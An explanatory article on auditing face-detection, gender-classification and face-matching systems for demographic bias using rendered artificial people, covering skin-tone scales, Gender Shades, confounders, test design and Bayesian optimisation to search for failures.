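# Testing machine-learning classifiers for demographic bias with simulated people

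## What is a simulated test for demographic bias?

Software that analyses pictures of people often works better for some groups than for others. A simulated test for demographic bias is one way to find out whether a particular program does. The tester makes images of artificial people, runs the finished program on them and counts its mistakes for each group. Because the people are artificial, the tester decides what every image contains, including the person's skin type, age and head angle, the lighting and the background.

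A face detector is a program that reports whether a picture contains a face, and where. To test one for bias, a tester can build a three-dimensional model of a head, place it in a virtual room and compute a picture of it from each of 200 camera positions. The tester then changes the skin from very light to very dark, keeps everything else the same, and computes the 200 pictures again. Every picture contains a face, so the detector has missed one whenever it reports none. In an invented example, it might miss 6 faces in the light-skinned set and 30 in the dark-skinned set. *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* (2018) describes a more complex test of this kind on four commercial detectors, in which skin varied together with age, head angle and expression.

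A *classifier*, in what follows, is any trained model that assigns a label to an input, and the word covers detectors and face-matching systems too. The example is a *black-box test*: the tester sends in images and reads the answers, without access to the model's internals or to the photographs it learned from. With commercial products there is usually no other choice, since customers reach them only through an online interface. The *error rate* of a group is the number of wrong answers on that group's images divided by the number of those images, and the *demographic gap* is the difference between the error rates of two groups. Here:

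gap = 30/200 − 6/200 = 15% − 3% = 12 percentage points

Expressed as a ratio, the detector fails five times as often on dark skin. But a ratio doesn't show how large the gap is. An error rate of 0.5% is also five times an error rate of 0.1%, though the two differ by only 0.4 percentage points.

### Detection, gender classification and matching

What counts as a mistake depends on the task. A face detector can miss a face or report one where there is none (a false alarm). The test above can reveal only misses. To find false alarms, the tester would have to add pictures without faces.

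A gender classifier labels a face "female" or "male", and it makes an error when the label is wrong. An artificial face doesn't belong to a real person, so the tester needs another source for the correct label. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, asked human observers what gender they perceived in each artificial face and treated their answers as the truth. Face detection is simpler to score because the tester put the face in the image and knows it is there.

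Face matching compares two images and decides whether they show the same person. The system typically computes a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold. In a *false match*, the system accepts images of two different people, and in a *false non-match*, it rejects two images of the same person. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. A false non-match can delay a traveller at a passport gate, while a false match can lead police to suspect someone who was never at the crime scene.

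A group can have more false matches or more false non-matches, and the two problems can have different causes. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which African-American subjects had more false matches than Caucasian subjects, and skin tone in the images did not explain the difference. It also cites a study in which African-American subjects had more false non-matches than White subjects. The better explanation in that study was that some cameras took poor pictures of people whose skin reflects less light.

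### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

Testers who compare groups by skin tone have usually used the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. Dermatologists devised it in 1975 to choose the starting dose of ultraviolet light for psoriasis patients with white skin, according to Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues (2024), in *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*. It classified patients by their answers to questions about how they reacted to the sun. In the current wording, which Goon, Banfield and colleagues (2021) reproduce and criticise in *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI*, type I always burns and never tans, type III occasionally burns and usually tans evenly, and type VI never burns. The original scale for white patients had only types I to IV. Types V and VI were added in 1988 to cover darker skin.

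The Fitzpatrick scale measures skin colour badly. Howard and colleagues measured the facial skin colour of 345 volunteers with a calibrated colour meter and compared the readings with the volunteers' self-reported Fitzpatrick types. Measured lightness differed rather little from one type to the next, and the types were more closely related to race than to the meter readings. Computer vision researchers have used an even looser method, in which raters assign a type by looking at a photograph. Howard and colleagues conclude that evaluations of vision systems should not use the scale to measure skin tone.

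The Monk Skin Tone scale is an attempt at a more suitable measure. Ellis Monk, a sociologist at Harvard, designed its ten shades to cover the range of skin tones in society, and Google released it in 2022. Ten shades was a compromise, because people would find a 40-shade scale almost impossible to apply reliably when labelling images, as Google's *A closer look at the research* points out. In *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, Monk and Eyee (2024) surveyed 2,214 people in the United States, who found the Monk scale more inclusive than the Fitzpatrick scale and about as inclusive as a 40-shade cosmetics palette. The survey is evidence about whether people can find themselves on the scale, but not about whether raters can place others on it. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) report that annotators gave the same Monk shade 38.8% of the time and came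 within one step 88% of the time. Lighting is part of the reason they disagree, since a person with the darkest of the ten shades can look like the third-lightest under a strong lamp.

A simulated test avoids the rating problem because the tester sets the skin tone instead of judging it. But the tester has to give the computer an exact colour. Each Monk shade has coordinates in standard colour systems, whereas Vasudevan and colleagues note that the Fitzpatrick types have no agreed palette. Two simulated tests that both report results for "Fitzpatrick VI" may therefore have used different shades of brown.

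### Gender Shades

The study that prompted much of this work, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), used real photographs. It tested how well commercial gender classifiers did on women and men with lighter and darker skin. Existing test collections were poorly suited to this because most of the people in them had lighter skin (79.6% and 86.2% in two well-known collections). Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's Fitzpatrick skin type. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The researchers chose this coarse split partly because a type judged from a photograph can easily be one step off.

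In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rates were:

| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

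A vendor might advertise the sort of figure in the last column, but readers couldn't infer the other columns from it. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark and well over half of each system's errors. Splitting the results by skin tone alone would not have been enough either, because Face++ did about as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. It did worse on women, especially darker-skinned women.

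Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether image quality could explain the errors, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and to vary less in pose. They looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, where lighter- and darker-skinned members appeared in pictures of similar quality, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's system made mistakes there only on darker-skinned women, with an error rate of 23.8%. Image quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but this result does not show that skin is the cause, and the two researchers did not claim that it was. They wrote that darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

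The results in the table don't show how any product on sale today performs. *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (McDuff, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the companies improved their models after the study. In June 2022 Microsoft closed gender prediction to new customers, a decision it explained in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. The method of reporting errors by group has lasted, and so has the question of what a gap found this way can mean.

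### Observation and experiment

*Gender Shades* was an *observational test*, in which the researchers used existing photographs and sorted them into groups afterwards. People who differ in skin type also differ in other ways, and any of those differences may cause the classifier's errors. A *confounder* is an attribute that varies with the one under study and may be the real cause of the errors.

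Imagine a gender classifier that pays no attention to skin. It mislabels 20% of women with short hair and 5% of women with long hair, whatever their colour. Now suppose that, in the photographs at hand, most of the darker-skinned women happen to have short hair and most of the lighter-skinned women long hair:

| Invented data | Errors, short hair | Errors, long hair | Errors, all |
|---|---|---|---|
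| Lighter-skinned women | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Darker-skinned women | 16 of 80 (20%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |

The right-hand column has a gap of nine points, but there is no gap within either hair type. A developer who saw only the totals might collect more pictures of darker-skinned women, when the model performs poorly on women of any skin colour who have short hair.

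Darker-skinned women in this population still experience twice as many errors, even though hair is the cause. An observational test can show which groups the errors affect most if the photographs resemble the people on whom the system will be used, but it provides only weak evidence of why those groups are affected.

With this table, one could fix the problem by comparing women with the same hair length, but this works only for recorded attributes, and only if every combination appears often enough. In the Pilot Parliaments photographs, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues, almost no light-skinned women have short hair. Collecting more photographs only partly helps, because even in a set with equal numbers of each skin type, lighting, pose and other attributes can differ between the groups.

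An *experiment* deals with confounders by changing one attribute and holding the rest fixed. The result is a set of *matched images*, alike except for the attribute that the tester has changed. The numbers that fix one simulated image are its *scene parameters*, written θ. Split θ into the skin type and everything else, r, and let L(skin, r) be 1 if the classifier gets the image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The experimental gap is then

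average over r of [ L(dark, r) − L(light, r) ]

with the same values of r on both sides of the minus sign. In an observational test the dark-skinned average runs over the hair, poses and lighting that happened to come with dark-skinned people, and the light-skinned average over whatever came with light-skinned people. In the invented case the observational gap is nine points and the experimental gap is zero.

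One weakness of the experiment is that the tester chooses the values of r. A detector might perform equally well on all skin tones in good light but fail on dark skin in dim light, and a tester who rendered only bright rooms would miss that failure. Even with well-chosen scenes, the tester does not learn how often each one occurs in the world.

### Two ways of making the images

Holding everything else fixed is hard with photographs, because the same person cannot be photographed with different skin tones. Computer-generated images make this possible, and there are two main ways to produce them.

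A *rendered image* is made from an explicit 3D scene. The software stores the shape of the head, the material of the skin, the lamps and the camera, and calculates the light that reaches each pixel. Skin colour is a setting that the user can change without altering the shape of the nose. However, McDuff and colleagues describe detailed 3D models of many different faces as slow and expensive to create.

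A *learned generator* is a neural network that makes new images after training on photographs. Early tests of this kind used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Diffusion models, a later type, build a picture by removing noise step by step. A generator can produce varied faces without anyone modelling them by hand, but the tester has less control over the result. It may return a man when the tester asked for a woman, or change the hair along with the skin because the two were correlated in its training photographs. Such errors can reintroduce the confounder that the experiment was meant to remove.

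With either technique the results may differ from those on photographs, a difference known as the *synthetic-to-real gap*.

Artificial images are also used to train models, which is their more common and better-known use. Training changes the classifier, whereas a test only records its answers, so the images have to meet different requirements. Odd-looking training images may do no harm if the model later performs well on photographs, but an odd-looking test image can cause an error that no real person would encounter.

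### Earlier tests with computer graphics

Engineers were testing vision software on generated images long before anyone used them to look for demographic gaps. In 1992 Robert Haralick complained in *Performance Characterization in Computer Vision* that nobody had established how well most published algorithms performed, which was "an awful state of affairs" for people building systems from them. McDuff and colleagues trace the general proposal to evaluate performance with graphics models to Haralick. Three years later, in *A Methodology for Quantitative Performance Evaluation of Detection Algorithms*, Kanungo, Jaisimha and colleagues (1995) described it as common to generate varied input images by changing their parameters and then plot an algorithm's misses against its false alarms. McDuff and colleagues also list later tests with adjustable graphics simulators, including work by Vazquez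 and colleagues from 2014 and several papers by Veeravasarapu and colleagues. In one of these, *Model Validation for Vision Systems via Graphics Simulation*, Veeravasarapu, Hota and colleagues (2015) checked how far assumptions built into video-surveillance software failed as conditions changed, both in simulated scenes and in real footage. They thought a simulation may support conclusions about quantities or only about qualitative patterns, depending on how faithful its models are and what the experimenter wants to know.

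## How is a simulated person built and varied?

Testers build the 3D scene behind a rendered image in stages, starting with the shape of a face or body. *Fake it till you make it* (Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft pipeline that covers all the stages for faces. Microsoft built it to make training images, but it could make test images just as well, and a tester could vary settings at nearly every stage.

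### Face shape and expression

A 3D face is a *mesh*, a net of points joined by straight edges into small polygons. The mesh in this pipeline has 7,667 points. Sculpting thousands of faces by hand would take artists far too long, so Wood and colleagues used a *morphable model*, a formula that turns a short list of numbers into a face. They started from 3D scans of 511 people with neutral expressions, removed hair and noise by hand, and fitted the same mesh to every scan. A given point then lies on the tip of the nose in all 511 faces, which allows software to average the faces and measure how each one differs from the average. The formula is:

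position of each point = average face + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + … + ψ₁E₁ + ψ₂E₂ + …

Each S is a pattern of differences learned from the scans, such as a wider jaw, and its β sets how much of that pattern to add. If S₁ moves the tip of the nose forward by 2 millimetres, a β₁ of 1.5 moves it by 3. An artist made the E patterns, which are facial actions such as opening the mouth, and ψ sets their strength. To invent a person, the software draws the β values at random from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the 511 people.

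A morphable model can only recombine the variation among the people in its scans. The 511 people scanned covered a range of ages and ethnicities, but some models are built from less varied groups. Feng, Bolkart and colleagues point out in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* (2022) that the most widely used model of facial appearance comes from 200 white subjects.

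The mesh also has a simple skeleton with joints for the head, the neck and each eye. When a joint turns, the nearby points move with it, and points between two joints partly follow both. For expressions, Wood and colleagues collected 27,000 sets of ψ values by fitting a face model to photographs, and added an animated sequence for movements that this method misses, such as puffed cheeks. The simulated faces did not wrinkle when they smiled or frowned, a gap that *Mesh-Tension Driven Expression-Based Wrinkles for Synthetic Faces* (2022) addresses.

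### Skin, hair and clothing

The software wraps a flat image, called a *texture*, around the mesh to give it skin. The main texture records *albedo*, the share of red, green and blue light that each point of the skin reflects, without shadows or highlights. Wood and colleagues took 200 albedo textures from their scans, each with two maps that add relief, one for shape too fine for the mesh to hold and one for pores. They derived the pores from the albedo by assuming that small dark spots are slightly recessed, so the method presumably turns freckles into shallow dents too.

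Skin is also translucent. Some light enters it, scatters and leaves a short distance away, which softens the edges of shadows. The pipeline simulates this effect, called *subsurface scattering*. Melanin absorbs part of the scattered light, so less comes back from darker skin. The shine from the outer surface hardly depends on pigment, so highlights stand out more on dark skin. Darkening a picture of light skin therefore doesn't give a picture of dark skin, because it dims the highlights too.

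Each head of hair has more than 100,000 separate strands. The library has 512 hairstyles and 142 beards, and numbers for melanin and greyness set the colour. The clothing consists of 30 upper-body outfits, 36 items of headwear, including helmets and headscarves, and a few face masks and pairs of glasses.

The software draws all these parts independently. This is mostly an advantage for a test, because hair length can't become a confounder for skin type if every skin type is equally likely to get any given haircut. However, some of the resulting combinations are rare among real people, such as the occasional feminine face with a beard.

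### Light, camera and final image

Wood and colleagues lit their faces with 448 panoramic photographs that record how much light arrives from every direction. Each photograph provides both the lighting and the background, so one of an overcast street casts soft grey light on the face and shows the street behind it. The software then places a camera at a random position around the head, points it at the face, and varies the focal length and depth of field. A rendering program traces the paths of light through the scene to compute the colour of each pixel.

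Rendering 100,000 images of 512 by 512 pixels took 48 hours on 150 graphics processors and cost an estimated $7,200. The images were cleaner than photographs, so the researchers added blur and noise before training on them. A tester who wants to know how a classifier performs with a cheap webcam must also add blur and noise.

Wood and colleagues have released 100,000 rendered faces for non-commercial research, but the set is less useful for demographic testing than its size suggests. Its labels cover facial landmarks and regions, and *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (Archbold, Hassan and Cheung, 2026) lists no demographic labels for it. A tester also needs the 3D scene to make matched images, because no one can change the skin in a finished picture without changing the rest.

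Making such scenes no longer requires a private collection of scans. *From Frames to Sequences* (2026) describes about 200,000 clothed characters composed with character-design programs and rendered in Blender, a free 3D package.

### Moving bodies

Testing pedestrian detection or action recognition requires whole simulated bodies, and for action recognition they also have to move. SMPL-X is a morphable model of the body, including the hands and face. One list of numbers sets the body's shape and another sets the rotation of its joints, so a tester can apply the same recorded cartwheel to a tall thin body and a short heavy one.

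Black, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *BEDLAM*, used SMPL-X to make videos of up to ten people moving through a scene. The movements came from motion capture, and a clothing simulator calculated how the fabric hangs and swings. Two years later Tesch, Becherini and colleagues (2025), in *BEDLAM2.0*, published a larger and more varied successor:

| | BEDLAM | BEDLAM2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Body shapes | 271 | 1,615 |
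| Motions | 2,311 | 4,643 |
| Outfits | 111 | 187 |
| Hairstyles | 27, made of flat strips | 40, made of separate strands |
| Shoes | none | 182 |

Both groups released code and many of the 3D parts, so a tester can re-render the scenes with different skin. The tester should first check for graphics shortcuts that affect some people more than others. In BEDLAM, the clothing simulation often failed on heavy bodies, so Black and colleagues painted clothes onto their skin. A test that compared heavy and slim people in these videos would also compare painted clothes with simulated ones. Tesch and colleagues removed most of this confounder by making 50 of the outfits in ten sizes, from XS to 6XL.

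Hair also caused problems in BEDLAM. Most hairstyles turned black when the researchers combined panoramic lighting with realistic shadows, so they switched the shadows off. BEDLAM2.0 uses separate strands, which render better but need more computing. A straight hairstyle starts at about 1 million points, while a complex curly one such as an afro can need 13 million.

Neither set includes children or amputees, and everyone in BEDLAM2.0 moves like a healthy person, without a cane or walker. A tester can't use either set to measure error rates for the people it leaves out.

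### Labels that come with the scene

Because the software has the position of every surface, it can output labels along with the image. For each pixel, it can record the distance to the camera, the direction the surface faces, and whether the pixel shows skin, hair or clothing. *Learning from Synthetic Humans* (2017) presents the first large set of artificial people with labels for depth, body parts and motion. Some labels would be nearly impossible to make by hand, such as the 679 landmarks that Wood and colleagues included for each face, about ten times the usual number.

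A demographic test needs simpler labels. Testers can use the position of the head to check whether a detector found the face in the right place. To score face matching, they can use the β values and the skin texture to identify which pairs of images depict the same person. The scene parameters θ also determine each image's skin-tone group, but human observers still have to label perceived gender and age.

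The exact labels that come with a rendered face can differ from those a human annotator would give. Annotators mark the jawline along the visible outline of the face, for example, whereas rendered landmarks follow the jaw itself, even when the head turns. Wood and colleagues trained a small network to convert rendered landmarks to the annotators' convention. On the harder photographs of a standard benchmark, the conversion reduced their landmark error from 8.43% to 4.86% of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. A tester who scored a commercial landmark detector against unconverted labels could mistake a difference in convention for an error.

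Software faults can also corrupt the labels. Each frame of BEDLAM2.0 blends seven moments to imitate motion blur, but the game engine saved the camera position for the last moment instead of the middle one, which the researchers needed. They noticed the error in shots with fast camera movement and corrected it.

### What a skin-type control changes

In a rendered test, "skin type" usually means only the albedo texture. One way to vary the texture is to recolour it. The head in *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* had a control that moved continuously from lighter to darker skin. Every pore and wrinkle stays in place, so the images match closely, and the tester can look for the exact shade at which a detector starts to fail. But the images still show one person in different colours. A simple recolouring leaves out how real skins differ in undertone (whether they look more pink, yellow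 or olive), in how evenly the pigment is spread, and in the contrast between the lips and the surrounding skin.

The alternative is to swap in textures from different people, as the Microsoft pipeline does with its 200 scans. These have natural undertones and blemishes, but they can also differ in ways unrelated to skin tone, such as the person's age. The tester needs many textures in each group for these differences to average out. BEDLAM has 100, drawn by artists and sorted into seven ethnic groups. The shares that Black and colleagues report work out to 24 Asian and 20 African textures, but only six Hispanic and six Middle Eastern. With six textures, one odd-looking skin can noticeably shift the result for the whole group.

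Neither method changes the shape of the face or the hair. This suits a test of skin alone, but the result provides little evidence about people whose skin, features and hair all differ together. Using whole scanned heads would keep each skin with its own face, but would again mix the effects of skin and shape.

The tester also has to define the levels. Feng and colleagues did so with the *individual typology angle* (ITA), which they calculated from two standard colour coordinates, lightness L* and yellowness b*:

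ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A skin with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has an angle of 45 degrees, and one with L* = 35 and the same b* has an angle of −45 degrees. Fixed ranges of the angle define six categories from very light (I) to dark (VI), which differ from the Fitzpatrick types despite sharing their numerals. The angle is objective and easy to compute, but it ignores redness, so two skins with the same angle can have different undertones.

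### Skin and light

How bright a patch of skin looks in an image depends on the light as well as the skin. Leaving shine and scattering aside,

brightness = reflectance × light

Skin that reflects 60% of the light has a brightness of 60 under 100 units of light, and so does skin that reflects 20% of the light under 300 units. Neither a person nor a program could tell the two apart from the patch of skin alone.

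Now take an invented detector that misses any face with a brightness below 30 or above 150, and test both skins in both lights:

| | 100 units of light | 300 units of light |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin (0.6) | 60, found | 180, missed |
| Darker skin (0.2) | 20, missed | 60, found |

A tester who used only the dimmer light would conclude that the detector fails on dark skin, and one who used only the brighter light would conclude the opposite. Testers therefore need to *cross* skin with light, which means rendering every skin in every light. They also need to keep the results for each light separate, because the gap disappears when the results in this table are averaged.

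The rest of the picture helps to separate skin from light. Suppose a wall behind the head reflects 0.3 of the light. Its brightness is 30 behind the light-skinned face, which is in the dimmer light, and 90 behind the dark-skinned face, which is in the brighter light. Both faces have a brightness of 60, so the light-skinned face is brighter than the wall and the dark-skinned face is darker. A classifier that receives the whole photograph has this information, but one that receives a tight crop of the face may not.

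A camera's exposure setting multiplies the brightness of everything in the picture by the same factor. If the camera adjusts exposure to keep the wall at 60, the two faces come out at 120 and 40, but if it adjusts to the face, the faces come out equal and the walls differ. Many rendering programs can imitate automatic exposure. If a tester leaves it on, darkening the skin may also brighten the background, so that the images no longer match. Fixing the exposure avoids this, but it can leave dark skin underexposed where a good phone camera would correct it. The safest course is to test every combination of exposure, skin tone and lighting.

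Feng and colleagues built a rendered benchmark, FAIR, around this ambiguity. It tests programs that estimate a person's albedo from a single photograph, for example to create an avatar. They bought 206 head scans with a fairly balanced range of skin colours and rendered them under 50 panoramic lights, with three heads in each image, producing 721 images and 2,163 faces. The scans were evenly lit, so their textures served as approximately correct answers.

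The accuracy of existing programs varied greatly with skin tone. DECA, one of the better-known ones, was off by 9 degrees of ITA on the lightest skins and by 84 degrees on the darkest. According to Feng and colleagues, such programs are biased towards light skin, so they interpret a dark face as a light one in dim light. GANFIT, by contrast, was off by 95 degrees on the lightest skins and 12 on the darkest. The researchers' own program estimated the light from the whole scene and used a more balanced set of scans. Its errors ranged from 11 to 18 degrees. Both changes helped, since the error on the darkest skins was still 46 degrees when the usual model of skin colour replaced the balanced one. A later program, in *High-Fidelity Facial Albedo Estimation via Texture Quantization* (2024), also did worst on the lightest and darkest skins.

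FAIR shows that programs designed to separate skin tone from lighting make errors because they confuse the two. A face detector may or may not make the same mistake, and a tester can find out only by varying both skin tone and lighting.

### Laying out a test

The attributes that a tester varies are the *factors* of the test, and the values that each one takes are its *levels*. In a *full crossing*, every level of each factor appears with every combination of the others, so the number of images is the product of the numbers of levels. An invented test of a face detector might use these:

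| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | six shades from light to dark | 6 |
| Face shape | random draws from a morphable model | 10 |
| Age | smooth or wrinkled skin | 2 |
| Head angle | 0, 30 or 60 degrees | 3 |
| Light | dim, medium or bright | 3 |
| Exposure | set for the room or for the face | 2 |

6 × 10 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 2,160 images

Each shade appears in the same 360 scenes, so the tester can compare shades overall or under any one condition, such as dim light with the head turned away. Every image has the same short haircut, neutral expression, plain clothes, room and distance from the camera, so the results hold only for people with short hair and neutral expressions in that room. Using five haircuts and five expressions would remove part of this restriction but multiply the total by 25, to 54,000 images. At the price Wood and colleagues paid, the cost would rise from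 about $160 to $3,900.

Each added factor multiplies the number of clips to render, which limits how many factors a test can vary. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert, 2026) used 8,400 video clips to cover every combination of seven skin categories, 20 actions, ten motions per action, two camera positions and three backgrounds. It left out factors such as lighting because rendering took so long.

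Instead of using a full crossing, testers can draw every setting at random for each image. The same 2,160 images can then vary 20 factors instead of six, but no two images match in everything except shade. A compromise is to draw 360 random scenes and render each in all six shades, which keeps the variety and restores the matching.

Matching makes the gap much easier to measure. Suppose the detector misses 36 of the 360 lightest faces (10%) and 54 of the 360 darkest (15%). If the two sets use different random scenes, the 5-point gap has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 2.5 points. If they use the same scenes, and the detector misses the darker face in all 36 scenes where it misses the lighter one, the gap comes entirely from the 18 scenes where it misses only the darker face. The standard error falls to about 1.1 points. Without matching, the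 tester would need about four and a half times as many images for the same precision. But in the full crossing, the 360 scenes contain only ten face shapes, so the 1.1-point standard error understates the uncertainty about how the detector would do on other faces.

The two designs also miss different failures. Suppose the detector fails only on the darkest shade, in the dimmest tenth of the lighting range, with the head turned more than 55 degrees. The full crossing has 40 images of that case if its "dim" level falls within that tenth, while random draws with angles between 0 and 60 degrees would produce about three. But if the failure occurs only between 40 and 50 degrees, the full crossing would miss it because it has no images at those angles.

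## How does an auditor search the possible images for failures?

An auditor can narrow the gaps in a grid by adding levels, but the number of images soon becomes unmanageable. Six factors require 5⁶ = 15,625 images at five levels each, and a million at ten. A face has far more than six factors to vary. *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* mentions three axes of head rotation, 28 facial actions and millions of possible lighting set-ups.

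### Smaller grids and random draws

One way to save images is to render only a chosen part of the grid, which statisticians call a *fractional factorial design*. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes such designs for testing vision models. With three factors at two levels each, the full crossing has eight images, but an auditor might render only these four:

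| Image | Skin | Light | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lighter | dim | turned |
| 2 | lighter | bright | frontal |
| 3 | darker | dim | frontal |
| 4 | darker | bright | turned |

These images can suggest that skin tone affects detection when it doesn't, even though each skin tone appears once in each light and once at each head angle. Suppose the detector misses turned heads in dim light, whatever their skin tone, and nothing else. It then misses only image 1, so the auditor sees one miss in two for lighter skin and none for darker skin. The gap appears because the only turned head in dim light has lighter skin.

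Sarkar's example, which covers five two-level factors in eight images instead of 32, could lead to the same mistake. The experiments do not show how serious the mistake would be, because they used simple shapes and scenes without people, and the two main ones analysed 5,000 and 400 images, not eight. The experiments also examined factors one at a time, which would hide the effect of skin in the earlier example of a detector that misses darker skin in dim light and lighter skin in bright light. Sarkar acknowledges that interactions between factors may require larger designs.

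Random draws avoid the multiplication, but they waste tests when misses are rare. An auditor who wants 50 misses to study needs about 5,000 images at an error rate of 1% and about 50,000 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the chance of finding no misses in 1,000 draws is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%.

Failures that require several conditions at once, such as dark skin, dim light and a turned head, are especially easy to miss. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes random search as inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare.

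### Bayesian optimisation

Failures tend to cluster. If a detector misses a face turned 80 degrees, it will probably miss the same face at 78 degrees. Bayesian optimisation uses this to choose the next image:

1. The auditor picks scene parameters θ, and the software renders the image s(θ).
2. The classifier labels the image. The loss, Loss(s(θ)), is 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong.
3. A statistical model uses all the results so far to predict the loss at every untested θ, and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is.
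4. A formula turns the prediction and its uncertainty into a score. The software renders the scene with the highest score, and the cycle starts again.

The model is usually a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the loss at θ by combining the earlier results and giving more weight to similar scenes. A *kernel* defines what counts as similar. The *radial basis function* kernel is

k(θ, θ′) = exp(−‖θ − θ′‖² / ℓ²)

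where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between two sets of parameters. The kernel equals 1 for identical scenes and falls towards 0 as they grow apart, and ℓ sets how quickly it falls. Let y be the list of losses observed so far, K the table of kernel values between every pair of tested scenes, and **k** the list of kernel values between θ and each tested scene. If the model starts with a predicted loss of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere, then after the tests

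predicted loss: μ(θ) = **k**ᵀK⁻¹y

variance: σ²(θ) = 1 − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**

At a scene the auditor has already tested, μ equals the observed loss and σ is 0. Far from all tested scenes, μ returns to 0 and σ to 1.

The usual score is the *expected improvement* (EI), the average amount by which a new result would exceed the highest loss found so far. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, traces this rule to work by Jonas Močkus in 1975. With Δ = μ(θ) − highest loss so far,

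EI(θ) = Δ · Φ(Δ/σ) + σ · φ(Δ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. A scene scores well if the predicted loss is high or if the prediction is very uncertain. Testing where failures look likely is *exploitation*, and testing where little is known is *exploration*.

### Three rounds on one factor

In an invented example, a detector misses faces turned more than 65 degrees, but the auditor does not know this. The auditor can test any multiple of 15 degrees from 0 to 90, with ℓ set to 30 degrees. The first test, at 0 degrees, gives a loss of 0.

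In round 1 the predicted loss is 0 everywhere, so only the uncertainty matters. It is greatest at 90 degrees, the angle furthest from the one tested. The detector misses that face, so the highest loss is now 1. The scores for the next two rounds are:

| Head angle | Predicted loss, round 2 | EI, round 2 | Predicted loss, round 3 | EI, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.00 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
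| 30° | 0.02 | 0.070 | 0.07 | 0.075 |
| 45° | 0.11 | 0.098 | 0.27 | **0.099** |
| 60° | 0.37 | 0.137 | 0.64 | 0.070 |
| 75° | 0.78 | **0.155** | tested | – |

In round 2 the search tests 75 degrees, next to the known failure, and the detector misses the face again. In round 3 it tests 45 degrees. The predicted loss is higher at 60 degrees, but the results at 75 and 90 have already removed much of the uncertainty there. The detector finds the face at 45 degrees, so after four tests the auditor knows that the limit lies between 45 and 75. Testing all seven angles would have taken only three more images. The search becomes worthwhile when several factors vary and there are too many combinations to test them all.

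Expected improvement does not quite suit a loss of 0 or 1. After the first miss, no loss can be higher, so the scores in the table are above zero only because a bell curve gives some probability to losses above 1. Frazier also says the method assumes a continuous function, and this loss jumps from 0 to 1. The score still directs the search towards likely failures and unexplored scenes, so it can work as a rule of thumb. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) adapts the model by passing its output through an S-shaped curve, so that every prediction is a probability between 0 and 1. Frazier also notes that most successful applications have at most 20 parameters.

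### Four commercial face detectors

Daniel McDuff, Roger Cheng and Ashish Kapoor brought this method to demographic testing in *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation*. They placed the head and torso of one artificial person in a room inside AirSim, a simulator for autonomous vehicles. Windows, overhead lamps and spotlights lit the room. The researchers varied six parameters continuously:

| Parameter | Range |
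|---|---|
| Skin type | Fitzpatrick I to VI |
| Skin age | unwrinkled to heavily wrinkled |
| Pitch (head tilted up or down) | −85° to 85° |
| Yaw (head turned left or right) | −145° to 145° |
| Mouth | closed to open |
| Eyes | open to closed |

They sent the images to the face detection services of Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++. They compared choosing images at random with choosing them by Bayesian optimisation with the kernel and score described above, a combination they took from *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012).

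For all four services, the faces that the detectors missed had darker skin and, to a lesser extent, older-looking skin than the faces they found. The difference was smallest for IBM. The researchers thought this was probably because IBM had improved its detector after *Gender Shades*.

After 800 images, Bayesian optimisation had found 724 misses and random sampling 503, a gain of 44%. It is unclear from the paper whether 800 is the total or the number for each service. The detectors missed 63% of the random images if it is the total, or 16% if each service received 800. The largest reported gain, over 500%, was for IBM, whose detector missed the fewest faces. This fits the idea that a guided search helps most when failures are rare.

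The services have changed since then, so the 2018 results don't show how any current detector performs. In June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to the US Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. Microsoft, Google and Face++ continued to offer face detection after the study.

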